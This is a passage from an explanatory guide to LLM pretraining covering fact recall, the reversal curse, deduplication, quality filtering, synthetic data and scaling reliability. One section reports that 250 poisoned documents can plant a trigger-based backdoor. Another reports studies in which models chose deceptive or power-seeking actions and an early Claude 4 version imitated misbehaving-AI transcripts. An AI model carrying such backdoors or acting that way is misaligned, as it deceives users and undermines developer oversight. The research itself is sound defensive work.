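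Collecting more web text may not help much, because different collections have similar gaps. Across five text collections, document counts for the same questions had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. Larger models did better, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that matching people on rare facts would take between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ weights, with the figure varying within their paper. That extrapolation now looks too pessimistic. Gemini 3 Pro scored 71% on SimpleQA, which suggests that recent models can recall many obscure facts, although SimpleQA doesn't sort its questions by frequency. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) describes recall as a joint function of model size and topic frequency, which earlier work had treated separately.

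Experiments with planted facts give a better estimate of how many times a model must see a fact to learn it. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) compares models trained with 16-bit arithmetic and with 4-bit arithmetic, which needs less computing power. Models rarely learned facts that they saw eight times or fewer, and recall rose mainly between about 10 and 100 exposures. The 4-bit models needed more exposures per fact, but this difference barely showed in the usual training loss. On synthetic data, the gap was 0.32 when every fact counted equally but only 0.04 when facts counted in proportion to their frequency. A developer who watches only the average loss could therefore adopt a method that saves computing power without noticing that the model has learned fewer rare facts.

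These numbers are not universal thresholds. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing knowledge back to pretraining data, shows that models keep learning and forgetting facts throughout training. Frequency alone did not determine which facts they retained, and when a fact first appeared may also matter.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) examined how recall develops during training. They trained small models, with 44 million weights by default, on invented biographies. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. To separate knowledge from memorised wording, they tested each person's attributes in sentence templates that the model had not seen for that person.

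The models learned in three phases. They quickly learned which birthplaces and employers were common overall. They then stopped improving for a while, performing no better than an ideal model that had no information about individuals. They began to link people to their own attributes only after this plateau. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.

During the plateau, the models developed the attention patterns they needed for recall. Attention lets a model draw on earlier tokens, and here it had to pick out the person's name when predicting an attribute. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of a fully trained one, the plateau disappeared.

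Data in which some people appeared more often than others shortened the plateau, since the models could learn to recall facts by training on the few frequent people, but it slowed learning about everyone else. Changing the mix during training worked better than any fixed mix, which suggests starting with uneven data and evening it out later.

The models also began to hallucinate as soon as they learned facts about individuals, making overconfident predictions about people they had never seen. This is consistent with the calibration argument, which applies only to averages over the pretraining distribution and not to people outside it.

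### Why wording and order matter

Kandpal and colleagues' document counts reflect both how often a fact appears and how many ways it is worded, because a fact that appears in 1,000 documents usually appears in many wordings. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) separated the two in *Physics of Language Models*. They pretrained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of those people and tested them on the other half. To answer correctly, a model had to use facts it had seen only in biographies. The table shows how average accuracy depended on the form of the biographies.

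| Biographies of each person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts in the same order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One, with the facts in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, with the facts in the same order | 41% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Repeating the same biographies did not make up for a lack of variety. Even a larger model that trained 1,350 times on a single biography of each person failed to answer questions about new people, though it could recite the biographies almost perfectly.

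Allen-Zhu and Li traced the failure to where the model stored the information. They trained simple classifiers to read a person's attributes from the model's internal activations. When each biography had only one wording, accuracy in identifying the person's employer stayed at about 2% until the words just before the employer's name. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the preceding birth date, university and other details, so the person's name alone was not enough to recall it. When each biography had five shuffled wordings, the classifier could identify all six attributes almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them.

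A developer may not have to rewrite everything, because varying the biographies of some people also improved accuracy on people whose biographies had only one form. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions and answers into pretraining, accuracy on new people reached 86.6% even with only one biography per person. Both results come from small models and artificial text, so the percentages will not carry over directly to a commercial model.

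Even many paraphrases of a fact may not teach a model to recall it in reverse if they all present it in the same direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each that kept the name and description in the same order. When the description came first in training, the model supplied the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, it supplied the description 50.0% of the time but the name 0.0% of the time, and it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

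One explanation is the next-token loss. In "Daphne Barrington is the director of...", the model learns to predict the description from the name, but it never has to predict the name from the description. Models can reverse a fact that appears in the prompt, so the problem is not their grasp of logic. Later experiments support this explanation. In a controlled study, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that training on facts in both orders almost eliminated the difference between the two directions. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) tested training that hides words and makes the model fill them in. Reversal worked only if the training sometimes hid the name the model later had to supply. Even then, the model seemed to store the two directions as separate entries.

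Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named a parent 79% of the time. When they gave it the parents it had named correctly and asked for their child, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. The comparison is suggestive at best, since the researchers did not know GPT-4's training data and its post-training may have discouraged answers about private individuals.

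The gap is smaller in newer models but persists. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts in the direct form and 74% in reverse. On multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder for models than direct ones, which the researchers take as evidence that the models know the association but can't retrieve it. However, multiple choice shows the model each candidate name, so it could be checking what it knows about that name in the direction it learned. The result therefore doesn't establish that the model stores the link both ways.

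### Repeat, restate, retrieve or abstain

If pretraining would otherwise miss a fixed set of important facts, such as drug interactions, it makes sense for developers to include those facts more often and in more varied forms. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend having a small model rewrite the relevant text before pretraining, and note that this model doesn't need to have learned the facts itself. The rewrites should change the order of the facts and use full names as well as pronouns. Adding question-and-answer versions during pretraining also helps. A million facts at 50 tokens each, in 100 versions, would come to 5 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data. Developers should check the rewrites, because any errors in them would be repeated too.

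Training text should also state important facts in both directions. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that the reversal curse persists even with trillions of training tokens, because so many facts are rare. They train models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. This gave far better results on reversal tasks than standard training with the same amount of computing. Developers who write reversed statements themselves need to invert the relationship as well as the words. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) cautions that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". The fact that every poodle is a dog, for example, does not make every dog a poodle.

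Retrieval is better suited to facts that change or are too numerous to teach, such as an airline's current fares. The system searches a collection of documents and puts relevant passages in the prompt. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models three Wikipedia paragraphs from a standard search method, accuracy improved for facts of every frequency, and most of all for rare ones. But the search was slightly worse at finding passages about rare facts. OpenAI notes that a model whose search fails still has to guess or abstain, so retrieval doesn't remove the need to teach abstention.

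For the birthdays of private individuals, the best choice may be to leave the facts out of the training text and train the model to say that it doesn't know. The abstention training is needed because people will still ask, and a base model will still produce a plausible date. This training has to come later and use questions that the particular model cannot answer. To find them, the developer can plot recall against the number of times a fact appeared, as *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) proposes, but should also test the model directly because frequency is only a rough guide. Adding the missing facts during fine-tuning is risky, because Zucchet and colleagues found that training on new people quickly damaged their models' existing knowledge.

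## Filtering the pretraining data

Developers can repeat and rewrite the facts that matter most, but those facts make up a tiny part of the pretraining data. Most of the rest comes from the web and includes spam, navigation menus and thousands of copies of the same notice. Nobody can read trillions of tokens, so developers use software to filter out unwanted text. They also have to decide what to add and how much machine-generated text to accept.

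### Removing repeated text

Deduplication means deleting extra copies. To find exact copies, software computes a short fingerprint for each document and looks for matches. For *K2-V2* (2025), an open model, removing exact copies reduced 48.8 billion documents to 40.2 billion.

Two slightly different versions of a news story have different fingerprints, so developers use a method called MinHash to find near-copies. It treats each document as a set of short word sequences. A hash function gives each sequence a number that looks random, and the software records the lowest number in the set. If two documents share a proportion s of the sequences that occur in either, their lowest numbers match with probability s. The pipeline in *FineWeb2* (2025), which covers web text in many languages, uses sequences of five words and 14 groups of eight hash functions. It treats two documents as near-copies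 if all eight numbers match in at least one group, which happens with probability

$$1-(1-s^8)^{14}$$

The software has a 92% chance of identifying two documents as near-copies if they share 80% of their sequences, but only a 5% chance if they share half. It keeps one document from each cluster of near-copies.

FineWeb2 compared models trained on 350 billion tokens with and without deduplication in several languages. Deduplication generally improved performance, but the gains varied widely between languages, and the amount of text available in a language did not explain the differences. Using the number of copies of each document to decide which documents to repeat improved performance even in languages where deduplication alone had done little. K2-V2 likewise values deduplication mainly because it lets developers choose how often each document appears, instead of keeping the number of copies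 found on the web.

Models need to see a fact many times to learn it. Deduplication removes copies but leaves documents that state the fact in different words, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that varied wording helps recall far more than exact repetition.

Exact repetition teaches a model the text itself. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found that models copied over 1% of their unprompted output word for word from the training data. One 61-word sentence appeared more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text. Models trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text a tenth as often and reached the same or better accuracy in fewer training steps. Deduplication also reduced the overlap between training and test data, which affected over 4% of the validation sets of standard datasets and makes a model look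 more reliable than it is.

Deduplicating whole documents misses much of the repetition on the web, which consists of templates, quotations and copied code inside otherwise different pages (*Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, 2026). The developers of the Pythia models deduplicated their data, but *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) found that this only slightly reduced the total amount of training text that people could extract, and attributed the small effect to the coarse method. Near-copies contribute about 80% as much to memorisation as exact copies do, according to an experiment that *Merlin* (2026) summarises. Developers who want to keep private or copyrighted text out of a model's answers therefore need to remove repeated passages as well as repeated documents.

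### Quality filters

Deduplication still leaves one copy of every spam page, so developers also filter for quality. The simplest filters use fixed rules. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) gives examples such as deleting pages that are in the wrong language, have too many symbols per word or contain certain keywords. Many developers also use a classifier, a small model that gives each document a score. They can train it to distinguish curated text, such as Wikipedia, from spam. Or they can have a large language model rate a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then train the classifier to imitate those ratings, which takes much less computation than running the large model on every page.

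*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that classifiers reliably improve benchmark scores because they mainly remove the worst text, not because the remaining text resembles the curated examples. They do this by favouring documents that are very unlike most of the low-quality text. Where there were enough curated examples to train on, models trained on the filtered text sometimes did better than models trained on those examples.

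Filters can also remove individual lines instead of whole documents. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) used a language model to label individual lines, so that an advert could be deleted without losing the article around it. GPT-2 models trained on the cleaned text matched or slightly exceeded the accuracy of those trained on the original text on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, with less data.

A quality score does not measure truth. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewriting a text in the style of Wikipedia can raise its score enough to pass the filter. A false claim in encyclopaedic prose could presumably pass for the same reason, and a correct answer in a badly punctuated forum post might fail. The 2025 survey also cites evidence that classifiers may remove good text in dialects and colloquial language, which could make a model less robust for people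 who write that way. Better benchmark scores therefore don't show that a filtered model will make fewer false claims, and a developer should measure its error rate separately.

### Planted documents

Some harmful documents are planted in the data deliberately. Anyone can publish a web page, so an attacker can try to poison future models with text that teaches them a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests can easily miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

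Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For Olmo 3, that would be almost 6 billion tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, on about 20 tokens per weight, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much and twice as much text. They used three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 72 models. They designed the poisoned documents to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger, which is easy to measure during pretraining.

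A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues also tried a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, and again the number of documents mattered more than their percentage. The same was true in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

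Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours and did not examine whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic post-training, so their results do not show that 250 documents would compromise a commercial chatbot. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. An earlier study they cite found that gibberish backdoors survived SFT and DPO, but it used models of at most 7 billion weights.

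Even so, developers can't assume that a large dataset will dilute planted text enough to make it harmless. If the threshold of 250 documents holds, an attacker facing a filter that catches 90% of planted documents would need to plant only about 2,500. Filtering helps, but developers should also check the trained model for backdoors.

### Text about AI systems

Text can also influence a model's behaviour without anyone intending it. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, a report released with the models in 2025, describes an early version that had learned from published transcripts of misbehaving AI. A single case cannot show how much such text usually affects a model.

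Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four models with 6.9 billion weights each. The models differed mainly in how much of their training data was about AI. One was trained on about 550 billion tokens of ordinary data. For another, the researchers used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, replacing about 9% of the pretraining data. For the other two, they added generated documents that made up about 1% of the total, including news articles, research papers and science fiction in which AI systems facing high-stakes decisions behaved either badly or well.

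The researchers then gave each base model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI has to decide whether to make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, such as deceiving people or seeking power. The added documents covered the first group of scenarios but not the second.

| Pretraining data | Covered scenarios | New scenarios |
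|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Text about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Text about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked at random would score 50%, so the difference between 45% and 51% is weak evidence that stories about bad AI make models worse. That difference also disappeared on new scenarios. The good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to situations they did not describe.

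Much of this effect survived post-training. All four models received the same SFT and DPO, including safety examples. With a prompt that asked for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. The gap was 25 percentage points, down from 36 before post-training. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra stories about badly behaved AI also ended up better than the ordinary one.

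Developers may not need to restart pretraining to use this method. Tice and colleagues found that a model trained on the good examples only in the last 1% of base training chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time after post-training. A model trained on them throughout did so 13.2% of the time, although it was trained on about ten times as much of the added text.

The researchers describe the harm to the models' abilities as minimal. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 49% for the ordinary model, 45% for the model with good examples throughout and 47% for the one that received them at the end. The model with good examples throughout had larger losses on some benchmarks, falling from 66% to 55% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, and from 85% to 74% on easy science questions. Each model was trained only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

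It is also unclear how much of the benefit would remain in a current commercial model. The models only had to choose between two written options, which is much simpler than acting as an agent over many steps, and the researchers did not use reinforcement learning. Their safety examples in post-training mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, whereas the test scenarios concerned deception and power-seeking, so better-matched post-training might have narrowed the gap further. Good examples in pretraining also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more broadly.

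### What heavy filtering can cost

Adding good examples worked better than removing text about AI. Tice and colleagues suggest one reason is that many of the good documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it. A model trained on almost no text about AI in such situations cannot learn from these examples.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that exposure to bad text can make later correction easier. The researchers trained models with one billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language. These posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data. They then tried to reduce the models' toxicity with SFT, DPO or steering, which shifts a model's internal activations while it generates text. The table gives toxicity scores on one set of prompts, where 100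 is the most toxic.

| Share of 4chan posts | No correction | SFT | DPO | Weak steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41.4 | 39.3 | 38.9 | 36.3 |
| 10% | 49.5 | 37.6 | 27.5 | 16.3 |

The model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic at first but less toxic after every kind of correction, though the advantage after SFT was very small. Li and colleagues think that training on more toxic text makes a model represent toxicity more distinctly, so developers can suppress it with less damage to everything else. In support of this, simple classifiers using a model's activations recognised toxic text slightly better when that model's training data included 4chan.

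More 4chan data was not always better. After DPO, the toxicity score was about 27 with 10% or 15% 4chan posts, but rose to 29 with 20%. Strong steering reduced toxicity further but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right share by experiment. The best share for a small model trained on about 20 billion tokens may not suit a larger one.

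These results concern toxicity, which a model can often recognise from the wording alone. A false statement about a drug can look like a true one, so the study gives no reason to keep misinformation in the data. It does suggest that developers should compare filters after post-training, because comparing only the base models here would have led them to choose the clean data and end up with a more toxic assistant.

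### Machine-generated text and model collapse

Heavy filtering also leaves less text to train on. *RePro* (2025) notes that standard pipelines discard much of the web text they collect, while forecasts suggest that the supply of human writing will soon run out. One response is to have a language model rewrite discarded pages or generate new ones. Other machine-generated text enters the data because people have published it online.

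Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, warn that training each new model on the output of the previous one can lead to model collapse. Rare content disappears first, and eventually the models produce text with very little variety.

This can happen even if every model learns its training data perfectly. Suppose that one of 1,000 documents is about a rare disease. A perfect model generates 1,000 new documents with the same probabilities, and the next model trains only on those. The chance that none of them is about the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, no later model can learn about the disease. When the process repeats, the chance that the disease has disappeared from the data grows to about 73% after five generations and 84% after ten. A topic that starts with ten documents has only about an 18% chance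 of disappearing within ten generations.

Real models also make mistakes that models trained on their output can learn. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 125 million weights on Wikipedia text, then trained each later version on text from the one before. Later versions became worse at predicting the original text and sometimes produced sequences that the first version would almost never have written. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into each generation's training data, performance declined only slightly.

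Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that such experiments mostly replace old data with new, whereas text on the web accumulates. They trained successive language models with 9 million to 125 million weights. The loss rose over the generations when each model's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to all the earlier data. The larger dataset doesn't fully explain this, because performance still declined when equally large datasets contained only generated text.

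They also proved a similar result for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. If E is the error of the first model, trained on real data, the expected errors after n generations are

$$E_{\text{replace}} = nE, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = E\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}\right)$$

After ten generations, the error is 10E if new data replace old data but only 1.55E if the data accumulate, and with accumulation it never exceeds about 1.64E. As data accumulate, each generation's output makes up a smaller share of the total, so the noise it adds has less effect.

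Keeping the original data therefore prevents errors from growing without limit in this setting, but it does not make generated text harmless. Image models in the same study still slowly got worse as data accumulated. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data can also do worse than one trained only on real data. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), some theoretical work shows that even 0.1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This does not contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who use "collapse" to mean unlimited growth in error, because a model's error can stop falling and still stay bounded.

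Larger experiments suggest that the kind of generated text matters a great deal. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights on up to 200 billion tokens. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased pages alone was no better than training on ordinary ones.

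Textbook-style material that a model had written from scratch was riskier. On its own, it was clearly worse than web text. A mix with one-third textbooks did better than web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mix with two-thirds did worse. Kang and colleagues think this pattern fits theories of model collapse, although they tested only one generation of training. Their comparison web text was also unfiltered, so rephrasing may help less when developers already filter their data well.

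A reasonable policy is to keep the original human text, use rephrased documents for perhaps a third of the mix, and be more cautious with text that a model writes from its own knowledge. Kang and colleagues measured success mainly by loss, which can fall even if some generated statements are false. They note that the developers of Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained heavily on generated textbooks, acknowledge an increased risk of hallucination. Rephrased text has a source, so developers can check samples against the original pages for invented details before training.

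## Choosing model size and length of pretraining

Once developers have chosen their text, they decide how many weights the model will have and how many tokens it will train on. The number of arithmetic operations that training takes is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. Meta's Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights trained on 2 trillion tokens, which comes to about 8.4 × 10²² operations. The same budget could train a model ten times as large on a tenth as much text. More weights and more tokens usually lower the loss, and Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models recall more rare facts. It is tempting to conclude that a larger or longer-trained model is also more dependable, but a model can become more accurate while its errors become harder to anticipate or notice.

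### Accuracy and errors in 32 older models

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. They came from OpenAI's GPT family, Meta's LLaMA family and the BLOOM family, which is an open model family from the BigScience research project. Some were base models and others had gone through post-training. The researchers tested them on five kinds of task and chose a measure of difficulty for each.

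| Task | Example | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add 3913 and 92 | More digits to carry |
| Anagrams | Unscramble "ngiotuq" | More letters |
| Geography | Name the largest city within 98 km of Altea | A less well-known city |
| Science | Multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | Human ratings of difficulty |
| Transformations | Shorten the keynotes in an agenda and shift the schedule | Longer texts and more editing |

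They put all five measures on a common scale by asking people how likely an average person was to fail each question. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18 out of 100 and "ngiotuq" scores 50. They asked each question in 15 natural wordings and collected about 4.2 million answers. Software classed each answer as correct, incorrect or avoidant. An avoidant answer was a refusal, a hedge or text that did not address the question.

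Difficulty concordance measures how closely a model's errors follow human expectations. A model has perfect concordance if it gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it. People can trust such a model with easy questions. Models made more errors on harder questions, but almost none had an easy range free of errors. GPT-4 came closest, with nearly perfect results on science questions up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model got 60% right even at the easiest level. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo, mainly on medium and hard questions, so people still had no safe range of easy questions.

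To study task avoidance, Zhou and colleagues looked at what a model does when it fails to give a correct answer. If i is the share of incorrect answers and a the share of avoidant ones, the proportion of failures that are wrong answers is

$$u=\frac{i}{a+i}$$

Suppose a base model gets 30 of 100 questions right, avoids 50 and gets 20 wrong, while a later model gets 50 right, avoids 5 and gets 45 wrong. Accuracy has risen by 20 points, but errors have more than doubled and u has gone from 29% to 90%. The real models changed in this direction. Avoidance fell drastically between the smallest GPT-3 model and text-davinci-003, an early assistant model, and wrong answers increasingly replaced it. By GPT-4, avoidance had almost disappeared. The LLaMA models followed the same pattern less strongly. Models also seldom avoided hard questions much more often than easy ones, so the remaining avoidance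 gave people little protection from wrong answers on hard questions, where they most needed it.

Prompt stability is the chance that an answer stays in the same category when someone rewords the question. For correctness, the formula is

$$s=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[P(\text{right again}\mid\text{right})+P(\text{wrong or avoidant again}\mid\text{wrong or avoidant})\bigr]$$

which the researchers rescale from its range of 0.5 to 1 onto a range of 0 to 100. High accuracy alone does not raise this score. If a model has a 90% chance of being right on every wording of every question, the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, so s is 0.5 and the rescaled score is 0. Stability improved with scale and post-training, although some questions at every level of difficulty remained sensitive to their wording.

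Wrong answers do less harm if people notice them. In a separate survey, Zhou and colleagues showed participants model outputs and asked whether each was correct, incorrect or avoidant. Futurism reports that participants misjudged answers between 10% and 40% of the time. The worst mistake, accepting a wrong answer as right, was rare only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are both simple to check. Participants could tell which questions were hard but were not suspicious enough of the answers. Most were not experts, so a chemist checking chemistry answers might do better.

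### Separating size from post-training

The GPT results do not isolate the effect of model size. The four base GPT-3 models range from 350 million to 175 billion weights and all trained on 300 billion tokens, but OpenAI then changed its post-training several times and did not disclose the size of GPT-4. The drop in avoidance up to text-davinci-003 therefore reflects both a 500-fold increase in size and the introduction of training on human feedback.

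A better comparison uses nine pairs of models, three from Llama 2 and six from BLOOM, each with a base version and a post-trained version that share the same pretraining. The post-trained models avoided far fewer questions and gave far more wrong answers than the base models, which suggests that post-training is a major cause. The post-trained BLOOM models had only supervised fine-tuning on many tasks, so human feedback is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The comparison is less controlled for the largest BLOOM pair, because the researchers ran the post-trained model with compressed weights.

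Model size or training length also seems to affect reliability. Among base models, the share of wrong answers rose considerably with training compute, even as accuracy improved. But compute depends on both the number of weights and the number of training tokens, so a developer can't tell from this trend which of the two to reduce.

The broad definition of avoidance also makes the older models look more cautious than they were. If a small base model responds to an addition problem with more addition problems, the response counts as avoidant even though it has nothing to do with the problem's difficulty. Much of the avoidance that disappeared in later models was text of this kind. Post-trained models gave more explicit "I don't know" answers, which Zhou and colleagues count as progress, but not enough to offset the overall decline in avoidance. The distinction matters less to users, who are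 more likely to be misled by a plausible wrong total than by a page of irrelevant sums.

The researchers do not think this pattern is inevitable. They suggest that developers wanted high benchmark scores and helpful-looking answers, and that post-training usually penalised hedging. This would also follow from Kalai and colleagues' argument about scoring.

### What later models show

Later models show most clearly that avoidance does not have to disappear. Artificial Analysis' "hallucination rate", which is nearly the same as u, differs widely even among leading models, and a model with only about a billion weights had the lowest rate on the older test. Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA results imply that u was 97% for o4-mini and 25% for GPT-5-mini, two small models from the same company. Size cannot explain differences this large and irregular, so a developer who wants a model to abstain should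 consider post-training and scoring before changing the number of weights.

Whether a model abstains also depends on what is wrong with the question. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4-mini. All four usually declined correctly when a question left out necessary information (scores of 0.92 to 0.95) and did fairly well when it contained fabricated evidence (0.78 to 0.90). They did much worse when a question rested on an impossible premise. Although o4-mini usually declined when a question left out information, on SimpleQA it gave wrong answers far more often than it declined. This may be because a model can detect a missing detail from the prompt, but not a gap in its own knowledge.

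The evidence on difficulty concordance is weaker. Zhou and colleagues published a collection of failures from four models released too late for their study, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. o1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". The two o1 models often spent 50 seconds or more on very hard tasks before giving a wrong answer. The researchers picked these examples to show that the problems persisted, so the collection doesn't show how common they were, and all four models are now old. For recent agents, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows only small gains in reliability from large gains in capability.

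Prompt stability has improved most, though not equally for every model. The four models in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* coped well with rewording that preserved meaning but were less steady when instructions conflicted. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) used a stricter test, which requires a model to succeed on all ten prompts in a closely related set. On instructions about word count, GPT-5 fell from 96% accuracy to 88% on the stricter measure, while Qwen3-32B, an open model, fell from 83.1% to 40%. If failures were independent, the figures would have fallen to about 66% and 16%, so both models' failures must cluster on particular instructions, which makes them easier to find and repair.

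When a prompt is instead repeated word for word, small models can give more consistent answers than large ones. *Are LLMs reliable?* (2025) had models write clinical notes, and the Llama models with one billion and three billion weights and Anthropic's small Claude Haiku produced identical notes every time. Larger models from the same companies varied more but were more often correct. Most of the variation was in wording, since every model kept the meaning the same more than 96% of the time. A hospital should choose between these models by correctness, since varied wording matters less than a repeated mistake.

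Larger models may also need more careful supervision because their mistakes are rarer. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warns that people may stop checking a system that is usually right, and that plausible citations and mostly correct summaries already get past users. A team could measure this by having reviewers check outputs from a small and a larger model, then counting the errors that remain. If reviewers catch 15 of the small model's 20 errors per 100 answers but only five of the larger model's ten, five errors remain in each set and the larger model is no safer.

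### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

An influential 2022 estimate put the most efficient use of training compute at about 20 tokens per weight. Developers now use far more, partly because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a large one. Meta trained its 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, examined whether the extra tokens still help after post-training. They took pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. For each checkpoint, they chose the best learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and averaged the results of three fine-tuning runs.

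The base model kept improving throughout pretraining, but after fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations labeled with human preferences, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one from 2.3 trillion. It scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on some standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. It did about as well as the checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of pretraining brought no benefit on these measures after fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, although the loss was only a few percentage points.

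They attribute this to models becoming more sensitive to changes in their weights as pretraining continues. To test this, they pretrained models with 15 million to 90 million weights on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens and then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. At first, the base model improves by more than the damage grows, so longer pretraining still improves the noisy model. Later, the damage grows faster than the base model improves, and the noisy model gets worse. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. The experiments with small models also avoid a weakness of the OLMo-1B comparison, where the checkpoints differed in learning rate as well as number of tokens because the learning rate was still falling during pretraining.

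A simplified mathematical model shows why this can happen. It is a two-layer linear network that learns the strongest patterns in its data first and weaker ones later. Learning a pattern of strength σ reduces the error by σ², but it also gives the noise another part of the model to disrupt, which adds 2dγ²σ to the expected error. Here d is the number of input dimensions and γ the size of the noise. The net change in error is at least

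$$(2d\gamma^2-\sigma)\,\sigma$$

which is positive once σ is smaller than 2dγ². If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a pattern of strength 0.4 raises the expected error after the noise by at least 0.04. The weak patterns that a model learns late in training are thus not worth their cost if someone is going to disturb the weights. Smaller disturbances postpone this point.

Fine-tuning more gently, with a lower learning rate or a penalty for moving far from the original weights, can protect what the model learned in pretraining, but it can also stop the model from learning the new task well. In the small models, choosing the best learning rate for the new task did not always prevent the decline. For example, after fine-tuning on mathematics or code, models with very long pretraining still became worse at predicting ordinary web text.

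It is unclear how much this affects larger models. Springer and colleagues did not see the decline in OLMo models with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per weight, and OLMo-1B began to decline at about 2,500. If the decline depends on this ratio, which the study does not establish, a model with 7 billion weights would reach the same point at around 17 trillion tokens. Olmo 3's largest model, with 32 billion weights, trained on fewer than 190 tokens per weight and would be far from that point.

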